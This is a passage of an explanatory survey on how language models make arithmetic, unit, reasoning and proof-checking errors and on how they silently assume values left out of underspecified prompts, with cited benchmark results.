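| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 168 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

The top three models got every multiplication right. They made errors only when adding numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits, which almost nobody needs to do without a computer. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers means keeping track of 2,000 digits, so some of these errors may come from copying rather than from adding.

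Most of Gemini's failures were easy to notice, because it ran out of tokens. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed, they gave complete answers that looked just like their correct ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

These models used high reasoning settings, so the results don't show how reliable they are when they answer quickly. Everyday problems also involve more than arithmetic. In the ORCA tests of late 2025, calculation slips made up only a third of the errors.

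### Wrong units and wrong scale

The wrong answer of 1,800 metres comes from dropping the units. Keeping them in the calculation exposes the mistake:

$$90\ \frac{\text{km}}{\text{h}}\times 20\ \text{s}=1{,}800\ \frac{\text{km}\cdot\text{s}}{\text{h}}.$$

The right-hand side is a distance, but not yet in metres. To convert it, the model has to replace kilometres with metres and hours with seconds:

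$$1{,}800\ \frac{\text{km}\cdot\text{s}}{\text{h}}\times\frac{1{,}000\ \text{m}}{1\ \text{km}}\times\frac{1\ \text{h}}{3{,}600\ \text{s}}=500\ \text{m}.$$

The kilometres, hours and seconds cancel out, leaving only metres. If a unit remains that does not belong in the answer, the model has missed a step or used the wrong formula. This check won't catch every mistake, because the units are still correct if the model wrongly starts from 80 km/h or calculates 25 × 20 as 450.

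A model can also get the scale of a number wrong. If a company's accounts list revenue of 4,250 in a table headed "$ thousands", its revenue was $4.25 million. A model that reports $4,250 has copied the digits correctly but is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Checking whether a result is physically possible also helps. *ClashEval* gives 49.45 as the correct answer to a question about the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating. The altered versions of the number show that it is in seconds. A skater would have to average about 200 metres per second to finish in that time, so the benchmark's answer must be wrong.

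Medicine provides some of the most detailed tests of units, because doctors use many formulas that combine a patient's measurements. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) checks each stage of such a calculation separately, so it can distinguish between taking the wrong value, unit or date from the patient's notes, failing to convert a unit, and getting the arithmetic wrong. A single score for the final answer would not show which of these errors occurred.

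*MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) found that most of a model's initial failures came from gaps in medical knowledge. But it grouped incorrect unit conversions with bad formatting and non-standard dates, so its categories don't show how common unit errors were.

The people who write the tests make these mistakes too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports more than 20 errors in the calculators behind a widely used medical benchmark. One calculator, for a measure of insulin resistance, multiplied by a conversion factor when it should have divided. The same mistake would turn a blood glucose level of 90 mg/dL into 1,620 mmol/L instead of 5, because the correct conversion is to divide by about 18.

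Another calculator used a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4 for fentanyl patches, making the equivalent opioid dose about 18 times too small. A model that did these calculations correctly could have lost marks because its answers differed from the benchmark's.

### What a calculator cannot fix

Giving a model a calculator, or letting it write and run code, solves most of the arithmetic problem. In Bie and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate at long addition with code than without it. The remaining errors came from not using the code or miscopying its result. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model may also skip the tool for a small multiplication that seems too easy to need it, and get the answer wrong.

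Even a perfect calculator works only with the numbers it receives. Mohsenvand proves a simple version of this point. For any problem that a model solves through a series of calculations,

$$P(\text{wrong answer})\le P(\text{wrong calculation})+P(\text{wrong input})+P(\text{wrong combination}).$$

A "wrong combination" means the model puts correct results together in the wrong way. An exact calculator reduces the first term to zero but leaves the other two unchanged. If the model enters 80 km/h instead of 90, the calculator will return 444 metres, the correct distance for 80 km/h.

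Mohsenvand's own system uses a very small language model trained to do one step of written arithmetic at a time, such as adding a single column. There are only 2,446 possible steps, so all of them can be checked. A proof then guarantees that the model's steps will be correct for numbers of any length, provided the ordinary software that arranges them works properly. The system got all 220 problems in the comparison right.

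But when a version of the same model had to turn word problems into calculations, it wrote the correct calculation only 92.8% of the time. In the other cases, the arithmetic was exact but the calculation did not match the problem.

Medical calculations show the same limit. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a system in which a model extracts details from a patient's notes and a generated program calculates the result. Of the system's 146 errors, 80 involved extracting details incorrectly. The other 66 arose later, for reasons that included faulty code, rounding rules and unit conventions. Answers with both kinds of fault were counted only as extraction errors, so more than 66 answers may have had problems with the program.

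Some of the extraction errors occurred when the model had to infer a fact rather than copy it from the notes. In one case, the notes said that a patient was taking atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, but the model failed to infer that the patient had high cholesterol. Repeating the calculation would not have revealed the omission.

A better safeguard is to show the inputs, with their units, next to the result. The user can then compare "90 km/h, 20 s" with the original question. For long lists, Haque and colleagues recommend keeping the data in a separate file, so that the program reads the numbers directly and the model doesn't retype them.

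Some software attaches units to numbers and converts them automatically. Given 90 km/h and 20 seconds, it would return 500 metres, and it would give an error for adding a distance to a time. But the model still has to label the numbers correctly. If it enters the speed as 90 metres per second, the software will return the wrong distance, 1,800 metres, without an error, because the units are consistent and the arithmetic is right.

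## Invalid inferences and self-contradiction within an answer

A model can copy every number correctly and still reason badly. Suppose a user writes: "Ann, Ben and Cal ran a race with no ties. Ann beat Ben. Cal did not come last. Who came last?" The answer is Ben, because Ann finished ahead of him and Cal wasn't last. The table shows three ways a model could get this wrong.

| Fault | Model's answer | Problem |
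|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | Ann beat Ben, so Ann won. Cal was not last, so he came second and Ben came last. | Cal could have won. |
| Contradiction | Ann finished ahead of Ben. Cal won, Ben came second and Ann came last. | Ann cannot be both ahead of Ben and behind him. |
| Mismatched answer | Neither Ann nor Cal came last, so Ben did. Answer: Cal. | The working gives Ben, not Cal. |

All three are logical inconsistencies, but the first answer correctly names Ben. If Ann really did win, every statement in it is true. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li and colleagues call this a *procedural hallucination*, meaning that the model reaches true statements through flawed reasoning. Their formula is too broad, though, because it covers any true statement that no single item in the training data supports, including a valid new deduction from two known facts.

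### How an early mistake spreads

A wrong step stays in the model's context, so it can become a premise for later ones. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model must find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and arrives at cos 28°. The step after the false identity is valid, but the correct answer is 152°.

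The simplest model of long reasoning leaves out this spread and treats steps like independent constraints. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, all $t$ steps succeed with probability $p^t$. For 100 steps at 99% reliability, that is about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

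$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% per-step reliability, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a small gain in reliability can allow a much longer task.

If 100 answers have 100 steps each and 1% of all steps are wrong, there are 100 errors. If they are spread at random, about 37 answers contain none. This 37% figure is often misleading because errors tend to cluster. If the same errors came in groups of ten, each in a different answer, 90 answers would contain none.

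One reason for clusters is that errors cause further errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a rough formula for the chance of failure at step *t*:

$$q_t\approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

Here $\bar q$ is the failure rate when all earlier steps are correct, and *c* is the effect of earlier errors. With $\bar q$ = 1% and *c* = 0.02, the chance of failure rises to 2.6% at step 50 and 7.1% at step 100. These values are illustrative because the paper does not fit the formula to data.

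This spread makes flawed answers worse but doesn't lower the chance of a flawless one, because it starts only after a mistake. If a model's average reliability is 99% over all its steps, including those that follow a mistake, its reliability before the first mistake must be higher, and more than 37% of its answers will be flawless.

The calculation is even less suitable for tokens, many of which matter little to the argument. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose separate error rates for *k* key tokens and the remaining *n* − *k*:

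$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

The paper cites a study in which about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. If only 9 tokens in a 100-token passage could go wrong, each with a 1% chance, the whole passage would be correct 91% of the time. The paper combines findings from other studies, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in the formula on a single benchmark.

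The calculation also assumes that a model never notices its own mistakes.

### From snowballing to self-correction

In 2023, models often supported an early mistake with further false claims. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and an early ChatGPT model on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before showing any reasoning. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745. In fact, 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

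ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These figures may be too high, because the correct answer to the decisive question was always "no", which favours a model that tends to say no. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first cut the error rate to zero on questions about senators, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. When GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

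*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes a similar problem in newer models. It takes false claims from reasoning that led to wrong answers and asks the same model about each one separately. More capable models make fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge, but they still make many about facts they get right when asked separately.

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether errors lead to more errors. They gave models a long list of words, each with a number, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, so one error did not automatically make every later turn wrong. Qwen3-32B was almost always correct on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

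The researchers then rewrote the earlier replies so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history of the same length.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models had thinking turned on. They stayed equally accurate even when every earlier reply was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn afresh, without access to their earlier chains of thought. That would not protect a model from a mistake earlier in the same chain. Lu and colleagues, cited in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), argue that reasoning models tend to amplify such mistakes instead of correcting them.

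*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures how well models correct their own mistakes within a reply. On average, models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prompted them to correct it, so they had the ability but weren't using it. Several reasoning models most often begin with a similar word when they continue after a mistake.

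Reasoning models can also be far more reliable than 99% per step. In a version of the running-total test with all the words in one turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that was 99% reliable per step and never corrected its errors would manage only 22 steps. GPT-5's result implies roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, though adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most reasoning.

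### Right answers from wrong steps

Measuring how often flawed reasoning reaches a right answer requires reading the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had experts mark the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. They looked for the first because steps that follow an error are hard to judge. If a model finds x = 2 instead of 3 and then correctly doubles it to 4, it isn't clear whether the second step should count as right.

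| Source of problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% |

The solutions came from open-weight models of 2024, so these rates describe older models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers and valid reasoning almost always occurred together on 500 MATH problems, because a wrong method rarely produces the right answer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning in that study, whereas Zheng and colleagues used people with doctoral-level training. Some of the difference may come from errors that the AI judge missed.

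The gap between correct final answers and complete solutions remains a concern for harder problems. *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, includes results for newer models. GPT-5.4 gave a complete solution in about 49% of cases and scored 75% on final answers, which only 40 of the problems had.

ProcessBench also tests whether models can find the first error themselves. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions, *a*, and on correct ones, *b*:

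$$F=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model that approves every solution scores zero. A model that correctly judges 95% of correct solutions and 30% of flawed ones scores 46. OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest at 87.9, while GPT-4o scored 61.9.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. More than half of Claude's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong steps. GPT-5 was best at finding the first error, scoring 69.7. Weaker models marked almost every step as correct.

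Gemini missed more errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions, which looks like the blind spot described above. But GPT-5 also caught Gemini's errors least often, so they may have been subtler.

### Frontier models as proof checkers

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had identified the errors, and the last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation agreed with the experts'.

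| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 was stricter, but it also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always over harmless omissions or choices of notation. These proofs are harder to judge than most because the researchers chose ones on which an AI checker had given inconsistent verdicts.

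Writing a sound proof and checking one seem to be partly separate skills. Invalid reasoning and incomplete arguments accounted for only 28 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures when writing proofs, but for 99 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted when checking them.

Short proofs are easier for language models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.97 and 0.99 at distinguishing correct equational proofs from incorrect ones. Their scores fell to between 0.71 and 0.75 when they also had to explain both kinds in detail.

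*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a checker may reject the step where a mistake becomes visible rather than the one that introduced it. In the cosine problem, a checker might notice only at the end that cos 28° is positive and cos 568° is negative. Kong and colleagues found that a proof may also contain a harmless slip before the error that ruins it, so their experts marked the first *fatal* error separately.

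### Step-level reward models

Developers can also train a model to check reasoning. An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a whole solution, while a *process reward model* scores every step. The scores can guide training or help choose the best of several solutions.

Having people label the steps is slow and expensive. A cheaper method has a model continue from each step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This measures how promising a step is, not whether it is true, so a mistake gets a good label if the model usually recovers from it.

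Math-Shepherd, a reward model trained with this cheaper method, scored 31.5 on ProcessBench, while one trained on human labels scored 56.5. The two models also differed in other ways, but newer work also finds that the labels matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports an improved training method, yet a model with much more step-by-step supervision still had the best overall result. Even that kind of model does much worse on harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

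*FG-PRM* uses six separate detectors. Three detect faithfulness errors (context, logical and instruction inconsistency), and the others detect calculation errors, false facts and fabrications. To train them, the researchers had Llama 3 70B insert each kind of error into correct solutions.

If $r_{t,i}$ is the estimated probability that step *i* is free of error type *t*, the solution's score is

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{6}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln r_{t,i},$$

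where *L* is the number of steps. A probability of 0.99 lowers the score by only 0.01, while a probability of 0.1 lowers it by 2.3, so one strong suspicion can sink a solution. The paper claims that length doesn't affect the score, but small deductions add up. With every probability at 0.99, a solution of 5 steps loses 0.3 and one of 20 steps loses 1.2.

In synthetic tests, the detectors were better than prompted ChatGPT and Claude 3 Haiku at detecting the three faithfulness errors and calculation errors. The chatbots were better at detecting false facts and fabrications, probably because they were larger and had more knowledge.

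None of these detectors checks for omissions, and a proof that covers only two of three cases can consist entirely of valid steps. A reward model may also miss kinds of error that its training data did not contain.

### Taking the majority

A simpler method, which needs no training, is to sample several solutions and choose the most common final answer. If each of five independent attempts has a 70% chance of being right, a majority will be right 84% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K from this method.

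Majority voting works because unrelated mistakes usually lead to different answers. When a question tends to produce one particular mistake, voting can lower accuracy. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and every wrong attempt gives the same answer, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Familiar riddles with a changed word are likely to cause this kind of error.

The *FG-PRM* paper compares the two approaches on 64 solutions per problem from Llama 3 70B, now an old model.

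| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88% | 48% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 89% | 53% |
| One detector trained on the inserted errors | 89% | 54% |
| Six separate detectors | 94% | 57% |

The separate detectors did best, but the researchers sampled only 100 test problems from each set, so a three-point gap may reflect a difference of only three problems.

Voting on final answers also leaves the reasoning unchecked. If most solutions reach the right answer through the same invalid step, that answer still wins the vote. Nor does this kind of voting work for proofs, which have no short final answer to count. Votes can be taken on each step instead, but in Hard2Verify, majority votes over quick judgements hardly improved gpt-oss-20b's score for judging steps. Giving the model more time to reason raised the score from 59.7 to 70.9.

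A single objection can be more informative than a majority vote for finding errors. Kong and colleagues ran a checker they had trained eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs approved it. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. Both changes would have been far larger if the runs had been independent, but runs of the same checker mostly share its weaknesses.

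### What a proof checker guarantees

Ordinary software can check some steps without relying on a model's judgement. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that tests mathematical identities while the model is still writing. In the cosine problem, trying θ = 30° would show that the identity is false, because cos 30° is about 0.87 and cos 150° is about −0.87. This kind of test can't check "Ann beat Ben, so Ann won", because that isn't an identity.

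A *proof checker* such as Lean goes further by accepting a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions, definitions and earlier results, which excludes both invalid steps and missing cases. Someone must first write the theorem and its proof in a formal language. In *FormalProofBench* (March 2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced verified proofs for 33.5% of graduate-level problems. That result became outdated later that year, when AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of major theorems.

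Those proofs are much stronger evidence than the approval of an AI judge, but only for the formal statement. Suppose a model translates the race puzzle into formal language and turns "Cal did not come last" into "Cal came last". Lean will accept a proof that Cal came last, since that is now an assumption. If the model instead adds "Ben beat Ann", the assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion then follows, so Lean will accept both a proof that Cal won and a proof that he came last.

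Misreading the task is also a common failure in informal proofs. In 43.6% of its failed proofs for AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 misinterpreted the problem or aimed at the wrong goal. A proof checker would catch this if a person had written the formal statement correctly, but not if the model had written it with the same misunderstanding. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) therefore tells the AI judge to reject a proof that proves something other than what was asked.

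For most everyday requests, nobody writes a formal statement. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model rewrites an informal proof as separate modules and then checks each one. The argument becomes easier to inspect, but a model still checks it. With a full formal proof, software checks the steps, and a person only has to compare the theorem and its definitions with the original question. The theorem statement is often short enough to read, even though the proof may run to thousands of lines.

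## What models do when the prompt leaves out a variable

An answer can be compared with the question only if the question has a definite answer. "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" has no definite answer because it leaves out how many eggs she started with. If a model replies "11", its subtraction may be correct, but it must have supplied the starting number, 12, itself.

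Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, use the egg problem to define missing information precisely. They describe a problem by its variables, the values each variable could take, the constraints that link them, the values already given and the target to solve for. Here the target is *y*, the number of eggs left:

$$y=x_0-x_1,\qquad x_1=1.$$

If Janet started with 6 eggs, *y* is 5, and if she started with 12, *y* is 11. Both answers fit the prompt. A prompt like this is *underspecified* because it poses a clear problem but leaves out information needed for a unique answer.

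An *ambiguous* prompt, by contrast, can be read as more than one problem. "Janet had 12 eggs and her sister had 6. She ate one. How many does she have now?" has the answer 11 if "she" is Janet and 5 if "she" is the sister. A model can give both answers in one reply. If the prompt instead leaves out how many eggs Janet started with, the model can't list every possible answer, but it can ask for the number or reply that she has one fewer than before.

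A missing variable doesn't always change the answer. In QuestBench's planning problems, a model must find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing their full starting arrangement. Sometimes the shortest plan is the same for every possible starting arrangement, so the correct response is that no question is needed.

### Choosing what to ask

Li and colleagues took a set of logic, planning and school mathematics problems and removed one necessary value from each. The model then had to choose from a list a question whose answer would make the problem solvable. The table shows how often four models chose correctly when the prompt gave no examples and didn't ask them to reason step by step.

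| Model | Logic | Planning | Mathematics in words | Mathematics in equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% | 96.7% |

The mathematics problems were easier partly because they were smaller, with three or four variables on average, compared with 38 in the logic problems and 46 in the planning problems. But a simple program that searched up to ten steps deep still chose correctly in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

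GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of every logic problem, but when information was missing, it chose the right question to ask only 27.4% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the gap between solving and asking, because the completed problems had true-or-false answers that a model could guess, and some problems had several completed versions, which gave it more than one chance.

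Those models are now old, and newer ones do better on the simplest problems. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to problems with several missing values and tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The equation problems had become so easy that the researchers had to write harder ones.

On the logic problems, models hardly ever treated an incomplete problem as complete, but they underestimated how many facts were missing. When two were missing, their guesses were too low about four times as often as too high. No model chose exactly the right set of facts more than 40% of the time, and telling the models how many were missing helped only a little. In conversations where they could ask one question per turn, they often stopped asking too early.

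Both tests prompt the model to look for missing information, so they measure how well the model can find such gaps but not whether it would look for them in an ordinary request.

### Why a definite answer misleads some users

Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, give a financial example in which the missing variable has only two possible values. An Indian mutual fund comes in two plans, Direct and Regular, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. Over the same three years, the Direct plan of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%. If a user asks for the fund's three-year return without naming a plan, either figure is correct.

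Let *q* be the question, *v* the missing value and *y* an answer. The probability of an answer is then

$$P(y\mid q)=\sum_v P(v\mid q)\,P(y\mid q,v).$$

The first factor is how likely each plan is given the question, and the second is how likely each answer is once the plan is known. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the people who ask hold the Direct plan and 40% the Regular plan. For a model that calculates perfectly, the second factor is 1 for that plan's correct return and 0 for every other number, so the sum gives 14.72% (Direct) a probability of 0.6 and 13.97% (Regular) 0.4.

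A definite answer keeps one *v* and discards the other. If the model always replies "14.72%", it misleads 40% of users without making any mistake in its calculations. Choosing at random in proportion to the shares is worse, because the answer is then wrong for

$$0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=48\%$$

of users. Averaging the two returns gives 14.42%, which is wrong for everyone. An answer that gives both figures with their labels is right for everyone.

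Gaps in a prompt compound, as constraints do. An answer that assumes three independent details, each true of 60% of users, fits only about 22% of them. Better arithmetic doesn't raise that share, because it only makes the answer more likely to be right when the assumptions fit. The model also has to estimate from what it has learned how likely its assumptions are to fit, and its usual assumption may be wrong for most of its users.

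A *silent assumption*, a value or reading that the model adopts without telling the user, can lead to several other failures. The model may answer a more familiar question than the one it received, such as treating a question about a fund as one about the Direct plan. It may also invent a premise. A model that assumes Janet had a dozen eggs adds a constraint to the prompt, much like one that summarises a third article the user never supplied.

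If the only available figure measures something slightly different, the model may report it under the name the user gave. Once an assumption is in the context, later reasoning can build on it. From "Janet had 12 eggs", the model can validly conclude that she has 11 left and can make five two-egg omelettes. Checking those later steps would reveal no error, although the prompt supports none of the numbers.

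### Three studies of mutual funds

Yadav and colleagues chose mutual funds because public records and formal rules let them calculate the correct answer for every reading of a question. They list five correct answers to "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?"

| Plan and way of investing | Period | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, gains stay in the fund | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct, gains stay in the fund | 3 years | 14.72% |
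| Regular, fund makes payouts | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct, Rs 5,000 a month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct, one lump sum | 5 years | 15.67% |

The figure for the investor who receives payouts is before tax. It is the highest of the three-year returns, yet this investor ended up with the least money, Rs 144.1 for every Rs 100 invested, compared with Rs 147.9 in the same plan without payouts. The measure accounts for when the investor receives each payment, so a higher return doesn't always mean more money in total.

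By QuestBench's definitions, the question is missing two values, the plan and the period, and is also ambiguous because "returns" can refer to different measures. Yadav and colleagues call both problems underspecification. They use the term *frame collapse* when a model commits to one reading without establishing it or telling the user.

They distinguish frame collapse from hallucination because the figure is real and matches the data, so a check against the data may pass it. Whether the answer fits the user's request depends on facts that the prompt doesn't contain. A reader who has only the prompt and the answer can see just that the model made a choice without saying so.

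**Vaguely named data.** In the first study, three models answered questions using data from a lookup tool. They gave 7 wrong answers out of 126 when every candidate had clearly labelled records, and 96 when the only record was vaguely named and did not contain the requested quantity.

One question asked for the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money invested minus the money withdrawn. The record contained only a "growth" field with the value 84,955, which was a month's change in total assets and so included market movements. GPT-4.1 reported a net inflow of Rs 84,955 crore (a crore is 10 million), 2.9 times the true figure.

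Such a mistake can reverse a conclusion. Large-cap funds had returned 8.2%, less than the 8.9% that India's Nifty 50 index had returned with dividends included. But the record listed the index's return without dividends, 7.6%, and all nine answers to one question stated that the funds had beaten the index.

The conditions that produced 7 and 96 errors differed in two ways, because the vague record also lacked the figure the user wanted. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested three small models with the single record but named its contents accurately. Mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the record concerned a different company, fund, plan or method. When it contained a measure closely related to the one requested, the models usually followed the user's wording despite the accurate label, and mislabelled answers fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72.

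In the second study, eleven current models had a choice of two plans, with every figure labelled. Most models set out both plans, but the order of the columns strongly affected which came first. In 130 of the 145 answers that showed both, the model began with the plan in the first column. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs.

Both figures were visible, so this is a milder problem than hiding one. The researchers did not test whether readers act on the first number. However, the order also seems to have affected what Grok 4.7 said about Regular, which it called "the standard plan" in eight of ten answers that listed it first and in none that listed it second.

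Models also made assumptions about how people had invested. One user wrote that they had "been investing" since 2021, which suggests several payments. In all 81 answers that made an unstated assumption about this, the model assumed a single lump sum.

In the third study, agents could look up an investor's details before calculating the proceeds of a sale. In one case, an Indian citizen living abroad was due Rs 536,350 after the fund withheld tax. An agent that treated the investor as a resident would calculate Rs 552,835.

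When the profile did not include residency, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for residents in all 20 runs and never mentioned that residency was missing. In another test, the model looked up the investor's residency status in all 15 runs but still repeated a calculation tool's figure for residents in 14 of them.

The newest models did better, though not on everything. In the test with vague records, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers out of 126, and mostly pointed out the problem or asked about it. In the second study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the missing detail in every answer on which the two AI coders agreed. The coders were these same two models, but an outside model that reviewed their answers also found none that filled in the detail without saying so.

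In the third study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the necessary facts without being told to and got both cases right in all 20 runs. But with the vague records, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 99 wrong answers out of 126. So a model that looks up a missing fact in one setting may accept the wrong number in another.

Yadav and colleagues warn that their studies show mechanisms but not how often they occur. They deliberately left gaps in the questions and chose the main models for the third study because those models had failed in earlier runs. They did not measure how often real users leave out such details.

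### Details revealed over several turns

Users often fill gaps later in a conversation, but by then the model may already have committed to an answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, first released in 2025, by splitting 600 complete tasks into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user asks how much profit a friend made on his house and gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in later turns.

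All 15 models scored lower than when they received the whole task at once, by an average of 39%. Their scores fell on every kind of task, including programming, database queries and mathematics.

The researchers used several controls to find out why:

- Putting all the pieces into one message gave 95.1% of the original score, so the rewording cost little.
- Restating everything in a final turn helped, but scores stayed below those for a single message.
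- Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn improved results by 15–20%, which also left a gap.

As in Zhang and colleagues' tests of changing requirements, the loss that remained after the final restatement probably came from the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed full solutions too soon, filled in missing details with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those solutions. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote longer replies than the others, and their performance dropped just as much.

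Most of the damage was to reliability. The team ran every task ten times and defined unreliability as the gap between a model's good and bad runs:

$$U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S),$$

where $P_{90}(S)$ and $P_{10}(S)$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores on the same task. When details arrived gradually, the 90th percentile fell by only about 16%, but the gap more than doubled, to around 50 points. A model could still do well if its early guesses happened to suit the later details.

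Two turns were enough to cause this. On a smaller set of complex tasks, GPT-4o's gap grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with two. Setting the temperature to 0 did not solve the problem, because small differences in early replies still led to different conversations.

The scoring favoured the gradual conversations, since a model received credit for its best answer in any turn. But the single-message control removes both the missing information and the extra turns, so it can't separate their effects. Zhang and colleagues' control conversations suggest that extra turns alone do little harm. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the drop to a mismatch with what the user intends. Laban and colleagues tested models that are now old, and their simulated user, which reveals one fact at a time, only roughly imitates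 a person.

### How often models ask, state an assumption or notice nothing

A model may be able to recognise an unclear question and still answer it directly. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one plausible answer. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

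Most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but models nearly always answered when given only the question itself. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, perhaps because the passages made the questions look answerable. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers.

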